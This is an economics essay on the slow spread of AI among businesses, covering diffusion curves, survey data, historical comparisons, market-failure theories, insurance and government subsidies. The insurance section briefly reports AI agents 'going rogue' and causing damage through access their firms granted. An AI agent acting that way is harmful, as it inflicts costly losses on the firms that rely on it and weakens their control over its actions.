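An S-shaped adoption curve can arise without any learning, if every firm already knows exactly what a product would do for it and adopts as soon as its own gain covers its own cost. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, use a decision of this kind, in which a producer pays a fixed cost to adopt a new method once the method is worth at least that much. They describe the fitted curves of Griliches and Mansfield as "purely statistical descriptions", which is fair, because we cannot tell from a good fit what produced the curve.

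At the hypothetical firm, integration costs $500 per employee, or about $14 a month over three years. The $30 monthly licence brings the total to about $44, so the firm gains over that period only if the one net hour the assistant saves each month is worth more than that. If hourly staff costs across firms of the same size were normally distributed, with a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $10, about 35% of them would gain from the assistant.

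If the cost of integration then fell to $200 per employee, an hour would need to be worth only about $36, and 67% of the firms would gain. Adoption would almost double even though no firm had learned anything new. As costs continue to fall, adoption becomes worthwhile for a few firms at the high end of the bell curve, then for many in the middle, and finally for a few at the low end, so the share of adopters follows an S-shaped curve.

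If this account is right, adoption should stop when price and quality stop improving. Firms with the most to gain, such as those with expensive staff or a lot of text to write, should adopt first. That matches the high use in information, finance and professional services. Some firms may never gain, such as a roofing company with very few documents, which is a reason to expect adoption to level off below 100%.

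The acceleration during 2026 fits this account better than learning alone, if better quality caused most of it. Lower prices are a less likely cause, because the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI grew faster before the steepest price cuts than after them.

Both explanations can apply at once. Some firms may not have heard of the gains, while others know about the product but would spend the time it saves checking its output. The two explanations imply different remedies, however. If learning is the obstacle, published case studies should raise adoption quickly even with today's products. If differences between firms are the obstacle, the same case studies would mostly confirm to non-users that the product isn't for them.

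### Waiting for a better or cheaper version

The hypothetical firm earns $48,000 a year from the assistant once it is in use. If the firm buys now and spends $100,000 on integration, it nets $44,000 over three years. If it waits a year and integration then costs $40,000, it nets $56,000 over the same three years, so it should wait.

The firm is indifferent between integrating now and waiting a year if next year's integration cost is $52,000, so the cost has to fall by about half within a year for waiting to pay. The firm would not wait a second year, because only one year of gains would remain. Even free integration would then leave it with $48,000, less than the $56,000 it could have had. In general, waiting pays only while the cost of starting falls by more than the firm would earn in the meantime.

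A large firm has less reason to wait, which helps explain why large firms adopt first. With 1,000 employees and the same gain per person, the assistant is worth $240,000 a year, while integration costs $220,000 using the earlier breakdown ($70,000 of technical work and $150 of training per person). The firm should therefore buy now even if integration would be free next year.

A firm has more reason to wait if it is unsure the assistant will work. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant will save the hypothetical firm nothing, in which case the integration cost is wasted. Buying now is then worth only $15,200 on average. If the firm waited a year, it could see whether the assistant worked at a similar company and buy only if it did. Waiting would then be worth more than buying now if integration cost less than $77,000 next year. Without the uncertainty, the threshold was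 $52,000. This assumes that a similar company buys first, even though that company gets no reward for the information.

Falling prices are often a poor reason to wait. A firm that subscribes today also gets next year's lower licence fee or token price, unless it has signed a long contract. Waiting for lower prices helps only when the one-off cost of adoption falls. Better models are also a poor reason to wait if the firm uses a general chatbot, because the vendor supplies each new one. But if the firm would have to rebuild a custom agent for each new model, waiting can be sensible for years.

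If firms were only waiting to adopt AI, they should have plans to do so. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% already used it and 20% to 23% expected to. Only about 3% of firms therefore seemed ready to start within six months, while nearly eight in ten had no plan to use AI in that time.

Firms' plans to use AI have been fairly reliable. According to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation in Washington, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025 and then rose faster. Allen notes that about 9% of firms planned to use AI at the start of 2025, and that use had reached that level by the end of June.

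Firms that are deliberately waiting with a date in mind therefore account for only a small part of non-use. A firm may also be waiting for something without knowing when it will arrive, such as an agent reliable enough to handle its invoices, and would truthfully answer that it has no plan to adopt in the next six months. But such a firm is hard to distinguish from one that has judged today's products not good enough, which is product failure.

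### How earlier technologies spread

The most careful comparison with earlier technologies is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024 and received more than 10,000 responses. They modelled their questions on a government survey that had asked about computers since 1984 and the internet since 2001. They then compared the technologies by years since the first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022.

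| Technology | Use for any purpose | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% after 3 years, 70% after 22 | 25% after 3 years |
| Internet | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 | Not measured separately |
| Generative AI | 40% after 2 years | 27% after 2 years |

Generative AI appears to have spread unusually fast outside work, where 34% of people used it after two years, compared with 5% for computers after three. At work it had spread about as fast as the personal computer. The computer's effect was not clear in productivity figures until the late 1990s, so matching its pace does not imply early productivity gains.

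Generative AI is also cheap to try. In 1984 a computer was expensive and an employer normally had to approve the purchase, whereas an employee can now open a free chatbot in a browser. Bick and colleagues therefore caution that equal rates of use at work do not imply equal benefits. They also think the low cost may explain why workers have taken up AI faster than their firms have officially adopted it. Of the people who used generative AI for work, 14% had not used it in the previous week.

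Comparisons of adoption speed depend partly on the choice of launch dates. If computers are counted from 1977, when three popular models were already on sale, they took seven years to reach 25% of workers, which would put generative AI far ahead. Bick and colleagues based their dates partly on answers from ChatGPT.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a later quarterly series from the same team, puts use at work at 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.0% in the fourth. Both are well above the paper's 27% for about the same months, presumably because the researchers revised their method. On the newer figures, generative AI at work was ahead of the personal computer after two years, rather than level with it. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had reached 45.2%.

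Technologies can also be compared by how quickly each grew from a given level of use, regardless of launch date. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares 16 European countries this way, because comparing by time since launch mixes how fast a technology spreads with how unequally it spreads at a given level of use. Counting use of any kind in the United States, the internet gained about 8 points a year as it rose from 20% to 60%, and the personal computer gained less than 3 points a year between 20% and 70%. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports that generative AI gained 10 points in a year to reach 54.6% of adults. So among individuals it is spreading at least as fast as the internet did, and several times faster than the computer.

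Cloud services are harder to date, because companies had used software over the internet before Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and many employees do not know whether a program runs in the cloud. The best parallel with generative AI is that some employees adopted cloud services before their firms did. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the cloud storage company Box, who recalls frustrated employees in the early 2010s signing up for Box accounts on their own. Their companies' IT departments often caught up a couple of years later. If generative AI follows the same pattern, the gap between the 45% of workers and the about 25% of firms that use it is temporary. But an employee's Box account stored files that colleagues soon needed to share, which gave the firm a reason to take over the contract, and private use of a chatbot creates no such pressure.

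Studies that cover many countries find much longer lags. Comin and Hobijn (2008) examined 15 technologies, including electricity and steel-making processes, in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), revises the average to 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extends the method to 31 technologies and finds an average of 41 years. It also finds that developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

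These 41 to 47 years are not comparable with the nine years estimated above for American firms, because Comin and Hobijn measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, while the nine years are how long it might take to spread among firms once it is there. The lags also vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the 2008 version. More than half of the variation came from differences between technologies and less than a fifth from differences between countries, so the average is a poor forecast for any single new product.

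They also find, more usefully, that newer technologies have arrived faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers. Generative AI is the extreme case. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, whereas ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. These figures measure only first use, so a single user is enough for a country to count. Three years later, most firms still did not use ChatGPT.

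Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, find that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them. The fits above can therefore help predict how many firms will use AI, but not how much they will spend. There is no good historical reason to expect Ramp's data on spending per employee to follow an S-curve.

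### Pauses that did not last

Short stretches of data have led to at least two premature reports that business adoption had stalled. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. It showed six-survey averages of Census Bureau data, in which AI use among firms with 250 or more employees peaked at about 14% in July and fell to about 12% by August.

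Willison redrew the chart in November 2026. The same group's average had risen from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, both measured with the wording used since November 2025.

Chance may have produced part of the apparent decline. Only about 2% of the businesses that answer the survey have 250 or more employees, or roughly 440 in each round. A single reading near 13% can therefore be off by about three points either way. Averaging six surveys reduces that error to a little over one point, so a two-point fall was probably not all noise. Allen also finds that adoption slowed in most of the large industries in the second quarter of 2025. Adoption among large businesses paused, or nearly did, in a year when the share of all firms using AI grew by 68%.

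The other scare came in December 2025, when Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the share of its customers paying for AI had stayed at 45% in November, with slight declines in finance and technology. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian would not say that a bubble had burst. Kharazian expected growth to resume if the models improved again or if early adopters worked out the best uses and other firms copied them, and thought the second more likely. This copying was already visible in the data, since adoption had risen in retail, construction and manufacturing, where few firms paid for AI.

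Growth did resume. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, which appeared soon afterwards, put the share at 46.6%, and Benaich puts it at 55.9% for September 2026. Kharazian's two causes closely match the product-quality and learning accounts. The best clue to which one restarted growth comes from ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Old and new customers increased their use at the same time in early 2026, which suggests better products more than gradual copying. But those firms had already bought the product, so their use can't show why other firms began to buy.

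Workers' use of generative AI also dipped once, from 33.3% to 31.0% at the end of 2024, in the series by Bick and colleagues. With about 3,500 employed people in each wave, this is about the largest fall that chance alone would usually produce, but it still has a big effect on forecasts. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of workers if it starts from the 33.3%, and about 11 years if it starts from the 31.0% one quarter later.

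Taken alone, two Census figures from early 2026 could also have suggested that adoption had stalled. The adoption rate was 18.9% in the two weeks to 25 January and the same six weeks later.

The same weakness affects good news, since the acceleration in the summer of 2026 covers only a few months. Ramp described adoption among its customers as slowing in August, when Anthropic gained 0.34 points and OpenAI 0.09. During those weeks the Census share rose from 22.4% to 23.8%. Both can be accurate, because more than half of Ramp's customers already pay for AI, and adoption slows once a group passes the middle of its curve but is still speeding up when about a quarter have adopted. People also remember these pauses because growth returned, but observers of expert systems in the late 1980s would have been wrong to dismiss the first bad year as noise. Twelve-week averages are the shortest stretch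 of the Census data worth comparing, and a change of direction doesn't mean much until it has lasted for two or three of them in a row.

### Organisations or technology

Whether better AI will speed up adoption depends on what is holding firms back. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI capabilities will. They were announcing STABL, a new research organisation that will study these limits. The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

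Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make the trials faster. The manager's approval queue in the slow proposal example is the same problem on a small scale.

They also see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and those where success is easy to verify, at which AI has improved rapidly. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. This complicates the claim that organisations set the pace of adoption. If AI is still poor at open-ended work, part of what looks like slow organisational change is a reasonable judgement about the product.

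The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) argues that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies because it runs on computers and internet connections that firms already have, people can use it by typing or speaking without special training, and better models reinforce both advantages. Firms can give their staff a chatbot without any installation comparable to the wiring a factory owner in 1900 needed before using an electric motor. The report cites a rise in the share of American employees using AI at work from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. Anthropic sells AI and benefits from forecasts of fast adoption, but the surveys of workers support the claim that use has grown quickly.

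These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the argument that adoption is fast is mostly about first use, and the argument about organisations is mostly about what firms do afterwards. Nearly half of American workers use generative AI for their jobs and about a quarter of firms use some form of AI, which is fast by historical standards. Yet only about 3% of firms had built new workflows around it by the winter of 2025–26. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, that share should grow slowly and not jump when a much better model comes out. The Census Bureau could test this by repeating its supplement, which has not run since February 2026, and comparing when firms build new workflows with when major models are released.

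AI may do some of the installation itself, which is the strongest reason to doubt that organisations will remain the limit on adoption. Most of the hypothetical firm's integration spending goes on technical work, and AI is good at writing and testing software links. If agents halved the $35,000 spent on those two steps, integration would cost $82,500 and payback would take about 21 months instead of 25. But deciding who may see the salary spreadsheet, or persuading the legal department to give up a check, would take as long as before.

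Firms could delay purchases because they expect AI to make installation cheap and automatic, but they would have to be very optimistic. The hypothetical firm would lose $48,000 by waiting a year to save $17,500. It should wait only if it expects AI to cut its total integration cost by almost half within twelve months. Some smaller firms would have reason to wait for a smaller cut. A firm with 150 employees would gain $36,000 a year and pay $92,500 for integration, so a 39% cut would be enough.

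## Market failure in the economist's sense

Showing that weak uptake of AI is a market failure requires identifying purchases whose benefits would exceed their costs, counting everyone affected, and explaining what in the market stops firms from making them. Slow uptake alone establishes neither, because AI will spread slowly even in a market that works well if it becomes worthwhile for some firms years before others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the same economics to rules about data, stresses naming the specific failure because the remedies differ. For example, it pairs hidden quality with disclosure and certification, and coordination failure with mandatory minimum standards.

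### The energy-efficiency debate

Economists have had a similar argument about energy-saving equipment. Analysts calculated that much of it would pay for itself, yet many households and firms did not buy it. *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2012) describes the view of McKinsey and others that the ground is "littered with $20 bills" that energy users have failed to pick up.

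*The Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Jaffe and Stavins, 1994) points out that the size of the gap depends on the standard used to judge actual energy use, and it distinguishes five. One counts the savings that would follow if market failures disappeared. A more generous one, which the paper attributes to technologists, also assumes away ordinary obstacles such as inertia and differences between users. A stricter one counts only the savings from corrections that are worth their cost. Most claims about "untapped" AI productivity use the technologists' standard.

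*Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2015) sorts explanations for the gap into market failures, behavioural effects such as inattention, and analysts' mistakes, such as missing some costs of adoption or ignoring the option value of waiting. Analysts can easily make the same mistakes about AI. An analyst who counted the 1.5 hours that the assistant saves and subtracted only the licence fee would conclude that the hypothetical firm was passing up $108,000 a year. Subtracting the time spent checking the assistant's output reduces the gain to $48,000 a year, and the firm must first spend $100,000 on integration. If the integration remains usable for two years, a firm that appears to be passing up $216,000 is avoiding a loss of $4,000.

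Checking and integration are costs, and a subsidy would only move them to taxpayers. They would exist in a market without any failure.

Gerarden and colleagues also separate technologies that would be worthwhile for the buyer from those that would be worthwhile for society. A firm that turns down a tool profitable for itself may be badly informed or have internal problems, such as staff who hide their use of AI. When the benefits go to third parties, even a well-run and fully informed firm will turn the tool down. Allcott and Greenstone complain that people often confuse the two cases in the energy debate. The same happens in the AI debate, since surveys of firms' own returns provide almost no evidence about benefits to others.

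### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons". Suppose half the AI assistants on sale are worth $50 per person per month to a buyer and cost $35 to supply, while the other half are worth $10 and cost $5. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $30. Vendors of good assistants would lose money at that price, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only bad assistants remain and pay no more than $10. The market loses the $15 of value per person per month that each good assistant would have created.

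If AI had this problem, good products would struggle to charge more than poor ones, and sales would rise once buyers could verify quality. Buyers do find quality hard to verify, since even honestly reported benchmark results can be a poor guide to how well a model will work in a particular office. Vendors also have reason to publish flattering results and leave out the others.

Yet the market for the leading models does not look like Akerlof's. Buyers pay many times more for frontier models than for small ones, and they shift their spending quickly when a better model appears. Firms can test a general chatbot themselves for a few dollars.

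Task-specific tools are closer to Akerlof's used cars, because a firm often has to connect a tool to its data before it can see how well the tool works. Even then, a short pilot may not reveal a small gain. Organisations seem to drop most of the task-specific tools they pilot, but dropping a poor tool is evidence of product failure. Akerlof's kind of market failure requires good tools to go unsold, and nobody has counted how many do.

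Poor information can also lead people to use too much AI. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this in a small artificial market. Participants did three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many systems were poor and how much participants could see about them. Participants without any information used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common.

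Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its training data, helped them avoid the poor systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but participants did not delegate more often. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating them all.

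This result comes from individuals making small decisions, and it may not carry over to firms with purchasing departments, which can run pilots and ask for references. If it does, published tests of AI products would do more to improve which tools firms buy than to increase the number of buyers. Hidden quality would then explain wasted spending better than it explains weak uptake.

### Lessons that rivals get free

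The hypothetical firm loses $4,000 by adopting the assistant if its integration work lasts only two years. Suppose a larger rival is going to install the same assistant anyway, and can save $30,000 on testing, security checks and software links by copying the settings that worked for the first firm and avoiding its mistakes. The first firm's purchase would then give the two firms a combined gain of $26,000, but the first firm does not buy because it considers only its own loss.

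A rival identical to the first firm would not have bought on its own either. By watching the first firm, it would turn a $4,000 loss into a $26,000 gain, and the two firms together would gain $22,000. Each firm would have a reason to let the other go first, and both might wait for years.

The firms could in principle solve this themselves. If the rival paid $10,000 for the first firm's notes, both would benefit. But rivals seldom trade such notes, partly because a buyer cannot judge them without reading them, and after reading them no longer needs to pay. The vendor is better placed to solve the problem, because a $4,000 discount is less than 3% of the licence fees that the first firm would pay over two years, and the vendor could recover it through an easier sale to the rival.

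The evidence that lessons spread between firms is fairly good. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, startups profited from studying other companies' use of AI, and the companies they studied presumably received nothing for it. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, attributes over 80% of AI's total effect on productivity to gains at connected banks. If that were right, an adopting bank would capture less than a fifth of the benefit it creates. The estimate is probably too high, because connected banks are likely to share customers and local economic conditions, so their productivity may rise together for reasons other than AI.

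It is less clear that these free lessons hold adoption back. A firm near the margin, like the hypothetical one, might buy if someone paid it for what others learn from it, but many non-users are far from the margin. A roofing company that would lose most of what it spent on an assistant has few useful lessons to offer and no reason to adopt for the sake of others.

### Staff trained at one firm and hired by another

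Firms may also train too few people if rivals can hire them afterwards. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) traced the movement of AI specialists among more than 16,000 American companies in *AI Spillover is Different*, using over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired from companies that had invested in AI, and this spillover was two to three times as large as that from other information technology. The gains were large when recruits came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, and small otherwise.

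The study covers specialists, and almost all of its data come from before businesses used generative AI. Teaching office staff to use an assistant costs the hypothetical firm only $150 each. If a fifth of its staff left every year, it would lose $6,000 of training annually, which is too little to determine whether it buys the assistant, and it would recover some of that by hiring people other firms had trained.

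But if a firm spent $1 million redesigning work around AI and the people who led the redesign moved to a rival, the rival would get much of the know-how for the price of their salaries. How much it could use depends on whether the knowledge fits other firms. Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that some of it does, but Babina and colleagues, who studied job descriptions, traced the gains from AI to knowledge specific to one firm, which a rival cannot easily acquire by hiring. Workers also bear part of the cost when they accept lower pay in exchange for training that raises their later wages, so the employer has less to lose.

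### Harms that firms leave out

Effects on third parties can also lead firms to use too much AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which each firm that replaces staff saves on wages but reduces the spending other firms depend on. Automating is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, so firms would not stop automating even if they could talk to one another.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) uses a similar link between one firm's payroll and another's sales, but reaches a milder conclusion. All the firms in this model already have the best AI and must decide how many people to keep alongside it. Under some conditions, keeping people is worthwhile for each firm as long as the others do it too. A temporary transfer within the industry can restore that outcome, which lasts after the transfer ends.

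A different loss appears in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), where reliance on AI weakens people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In simplified form:

private value = current benefit of AI + small weight × remaining human ability

social value = current benefit of AI + larger weight × remaining human ability

If more AI reduces human ability, the amount that is best for the firm exceeds the amount that is best for society.

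These theoretical results depend on the models' assumptions. The first mechanism is unlikely to matter much yet, since very few firms have cut staff because of AI. The models do show that an effect on third parties is not enough to justify subsidizing adoption. The case for a subsidy depends on whether the benefits to others outweigh the harms, and the answer could differ between a tool that helps staff and one that replaces them.

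### Each side waiting for the other

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a problem specific to general-purpose technologies. Improving the core technology makes its users' inventions more valuable, and those inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology further. Neither the technology's developers nor its users get the full benefit of their own investment, so both invest too little, or each waits for the other to start.

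Suppose a vendor could spend $2 million to build an agent that handles company accounts, and 100 firms could use it if each first spent $20,000 tidying its records. The agent is worth $60,000 to each firm, and the vendor would charge $30,000. If everybody goes ahead, the vendor earns $1 million and each firm gains $10,000. But a firm loses $20,000 if it tidies its records and no agent is built, and the vendor loses $2 million if it builds the agent and no firm is ready. Both outcomes, everybody investing and nobody investing, are therefore stable, because neither the vendor nor any firm would gain by changing course alone.

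Such a market would stay stuck until something assured each side that the other would act, such as a large advance order or a common technical standard. But AI vendors are not waiting. They release new models every few months, and Microsoft even sends engineers to install its products, while most adopters have changed nothing about their business. This pattern does not fit mutual waiting very well, and product failure would also produce it.

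Firms may also wait for one another. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tested this in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries (*Innovation without borders?*). They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, then told a randomly chosen half the true figures. On average, firms had underestimated investment by competitors in their own country by 14 percentage points. Firms given the true figures planned to put 10.1% of their next year's investment into AI, compared with 8.3% among the rest.

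When a firm raised its estimate of the share of domestic competitors that invested by one percentage point, it raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. News about foreign competitors had no clear effect. The domestic result is good evidence that firms respond to one another, which a coordination failure requires. It does not show that they are stuck in a bad outcome, because firms may respond to one another even if the market has only one stable outcome.

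If firms learn from competitors' choices that AI is useful, the new investment is probably worthwhile. If they invest only to avoid losing customers to a competitor, much of one firm's gain is another's loss. Baumann and colleagues cannot fully separate the two motives, but firms responded more strongly in less concentrated markets, which suggests that competition is part of the reason.

### Liability and missing insurance

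Suppose an agent that pays invoices would save the hypothetical firm $40,000 a year, with a 1% chance each year of a mistake costing $2 million. The average loss is $20,000 a year, so the agent is worth having. But $2 million is a tenth of the firm's payroll, and a cautious owner would decline. An insurer covering many such firms could charge each one $26,000 a year and expect a profit, and the firm would keep $14,000 a year without the risk. If no insurer offers the policy, the firm does not buy an agent that would be worth having.

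Some firms seem to be holding back for this reason. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable further down the chain "is just stopping the activity". AlixPartners earns money from helping companies with such transformations.

Insurers used to cover many AI losses unintentionally, because their standard policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* how this is changing in the United States. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts most standard liability forms introduced an optional clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Some twenty years ago, insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies in the same way, then sold separate cover for it.

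Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of excluding AI. Several insurers also sell specialist policies that cover AI's invented facts or models that underperform. Cases are hard when an agent causes damage using access the firm deliberately gave it, because there is no hacker and perhaps no break-in. Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices.

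Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance companies. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Demand was strongest among firms with high exposure and severe past failures. That is a warning sign for insurers, which face Akerlof's problem as the uninformed party because they find it hard to check how well a customer manages its AI. If they charge everyone the same price, careful firms may find it too high and drop out, leaving the riskiest customers.

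Even if insurers could judge every customer perfectly, they would still face the risk of many customers making claims at once. If 1,000 firms bought the $26,000 policy and their mistakes were independent, the insurer would collect $26 million a year and pay about ten claims, or $20 million. If the firms all relied on one model and a single fault hit them all at once, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but few insurers could survive a $2 billion payout in one year.

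Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They conclude that the clearest new problem for insurers is the dependence of many firms on a few underlying models. They worked from insurers' public statements, which may differ from what a policy would pay.

An insurer's refusal to cover such a risk reflects a real danger, so it is only partly a market failure. A government could share the extreme losses, as some did with terrorism. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report that makes this comparison. The September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, and insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the organisations behind the report,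 has a commercial interest in specialist AI cover.

The same report found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor price its risk, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Firms with such policies may be getting free AI cover, which would encourage them to use more AI than they otherwise would. As more policies exclude AI, these firms lose that cover and may have to pay for the risk they create.

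The new exclusion has not visibly slowed adoption so far. The share of American firms using AI grew faster during 2026, after the exclusion appeared. Most of that use is drafting and searching, where a mistake rarely leads to a lawsuit. Liability is a much better explanation for the slow spread of agents that spend money or deal with customers on their own.

### Dependence on one vendor

A firm that has spent $100,000 connecting to one vendor's product is in a weak bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal. At the hypothetical firm, the assistant is worth $50 per person per month before the licence fee, so the firm would keep paying even if the vendor raised the fee from $30 to almost $50. If the fee rose to $40 after the first year, the firm would need just over three years to recover the $100,000, instead of 25 months. A firm that expects such an increase may decline a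 purchase that would be worthwhile at a steady price.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. It should deter businesses from buying AI that needs a lot of integration, and have little effect on chatbot purchases. AI use roughly fits this pattern, but the cost of integration alone would also produce it. Token prices also fell sharply in 2026 and customers switched vendors easily, so there is little sign yet of vendors exploiting captive customers. That could change if, as Smolin suggests, vendors are putting growth ahead of profit.

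Smaller firms may be more exposed. Weinberg (2025), in *A Framework for the Adoption and Integration of Generative AI*, describes midsize organisations as more dependent on outside vendors because they lack in-house specialists, but the paper gives no data on how much this matters. A vendor can reduce the problem by guaranteeing its price for several years, and it has good reason to do so if the guarantee wins the sale. However, a price guarantee does not help if the vendor's model fails or disappears, and it does not stop firms from crowding onto the same popular model, which raises insurers' risk of simultaneous losses.

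### What happened when governments tried to help

The United Kingdom's Help to Grow: Digital scheme is a useful test of subsidies, although it covered older kinds of software. It offered firms half the cost of approved software for up to a year, to a maximum of £5,000. The scheme opened in January 2022 with accounting and customer relationship management software, and added online shop software in July. Its website also gave advice.

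| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About three and a half years | Just over one year |
| Firms supported | 100,000 | 830 redeemed vouchers |
| Cost | £296 million | £19.8 million |

RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) found that 1,507 firms applied and 1,377 received vouchers, and that firms redeemed 60% of those vouchers. At an even pace, the scheme would have reached almost 29,000 firms in its first year, but it reached about 3% of that number. In its closure notice, *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow*, the government said it could not justify the continued cost with such low take-up. In *Closure of Help to Grow*, the trade body techUK called for other support, for example through the tax system.

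The final spending figure, about £24,000 per redeemed voucher, comes from a letter by the minister, Hollinrake (2024), who corrected an earlier estimate of £31.4 million. Even if every redeemed voucher had been worth the full £5,000, the discounts would have cost only £4.2 million, so almost four fifths of the money went elsewhere, presumably on the website, marketing and administration. Much of that spending would have been spread over more firms if the scheme had grown.

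Many firms did not know the scheme existed. RSM UK Consulting also found that many of those that used it already knew which software they needed, although the government had intended it for firms that did not. Some wanted products missing from the approved list, which the government had kept narrow partly for fear of fraud. The government had planned to add individual expert advice, the remedy best suited to a lack of knowledge, but the scheme closed first.

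In a follow-up survey, 75% of participating firms said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. If that share holds for all firms that redeemed a voucher, each additional purchase cost taxpayers about £32,000. But only 106 firms answered, or 9% of those asked, and people who have received a discount may exaggerate its importance. The scheme's early closure also ended plans to measure its effects with a more rigorous design.

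A similar voucher would do little for AI that needs integration. On the earlier figures, a firm with 20 staff would need 15 years to recover its costs. A voucher for half its licence fees for a year would save it $3,600 and shorten that to about 14.5 years. For a chatbot without integration, the voucher would reduce a cost that is already small.

Information may be a cheaper remedy. The trial by Baumann and colleagues raised the planned share of investment going to AI by about a fifth by telling firms what their competitors had done. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in an earlier trial with the Bank of Italy, factories similarly began installing or upgrading robots when they learned they were behind. But the European firms reported only plans, and executives have often done less with AI than they planned. A campaign that makes firms afraid of falling behind could also persuade some to buy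 tools they do not need.

The British government is trying again with plans for AI adoption in particular sectors, published in June and July 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The department's survey interviews ended in April, so the doubling of AI use they recorded came before the plans were published.

### What firms and vendors can fix themselves

Many economists would leave most of these problems to the market. Hidden costs and inconvenience exist in every market, and a business can make money by reducing them. A vendor with a good product can offer a free trial or charge only for completed work, but a vendor with a poor product could not afford to. OpenAI is interested in charging for completed work, which would help solve Akerlof's problem without a regulator. Resellers that install the same system for ten similar firms apply what they learn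 at one firm to the next and charge for it, so later firms no longer get those lessons for free.

The same process is at an early stage in insurance. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring also gives an insurer information about its customers that it would otherwise lack. That sum is very small compared with the possible losses, though, and Harbor cannot remove the risk that one faulty model harms all its customers at once.

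A subsidy can also cause purchases that should not happen. With an hour of checking a month, the assistant is worth only $25 per employee, so the hypothetical firm would lose $12,000 a year by buying it and should decline. If the government paid half the licence, the firm would gain $24,000 a year and buy. Taxpayers would pay $36,000, leaving the country $12,000 a year worse off before integration costs, even though the rise in AI use would look like a success in the statistics.

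That calculation assumes the assistant costs the vendor $30 to supply. If it costs only $20, each licence creates $5 a month of value even with the extra checking, and the vendor's high price prevents a worthwhile exchange. A subsidy would then do some good, but it would also pay part of the vendor's profit, and the vendor might respond by raising the price.

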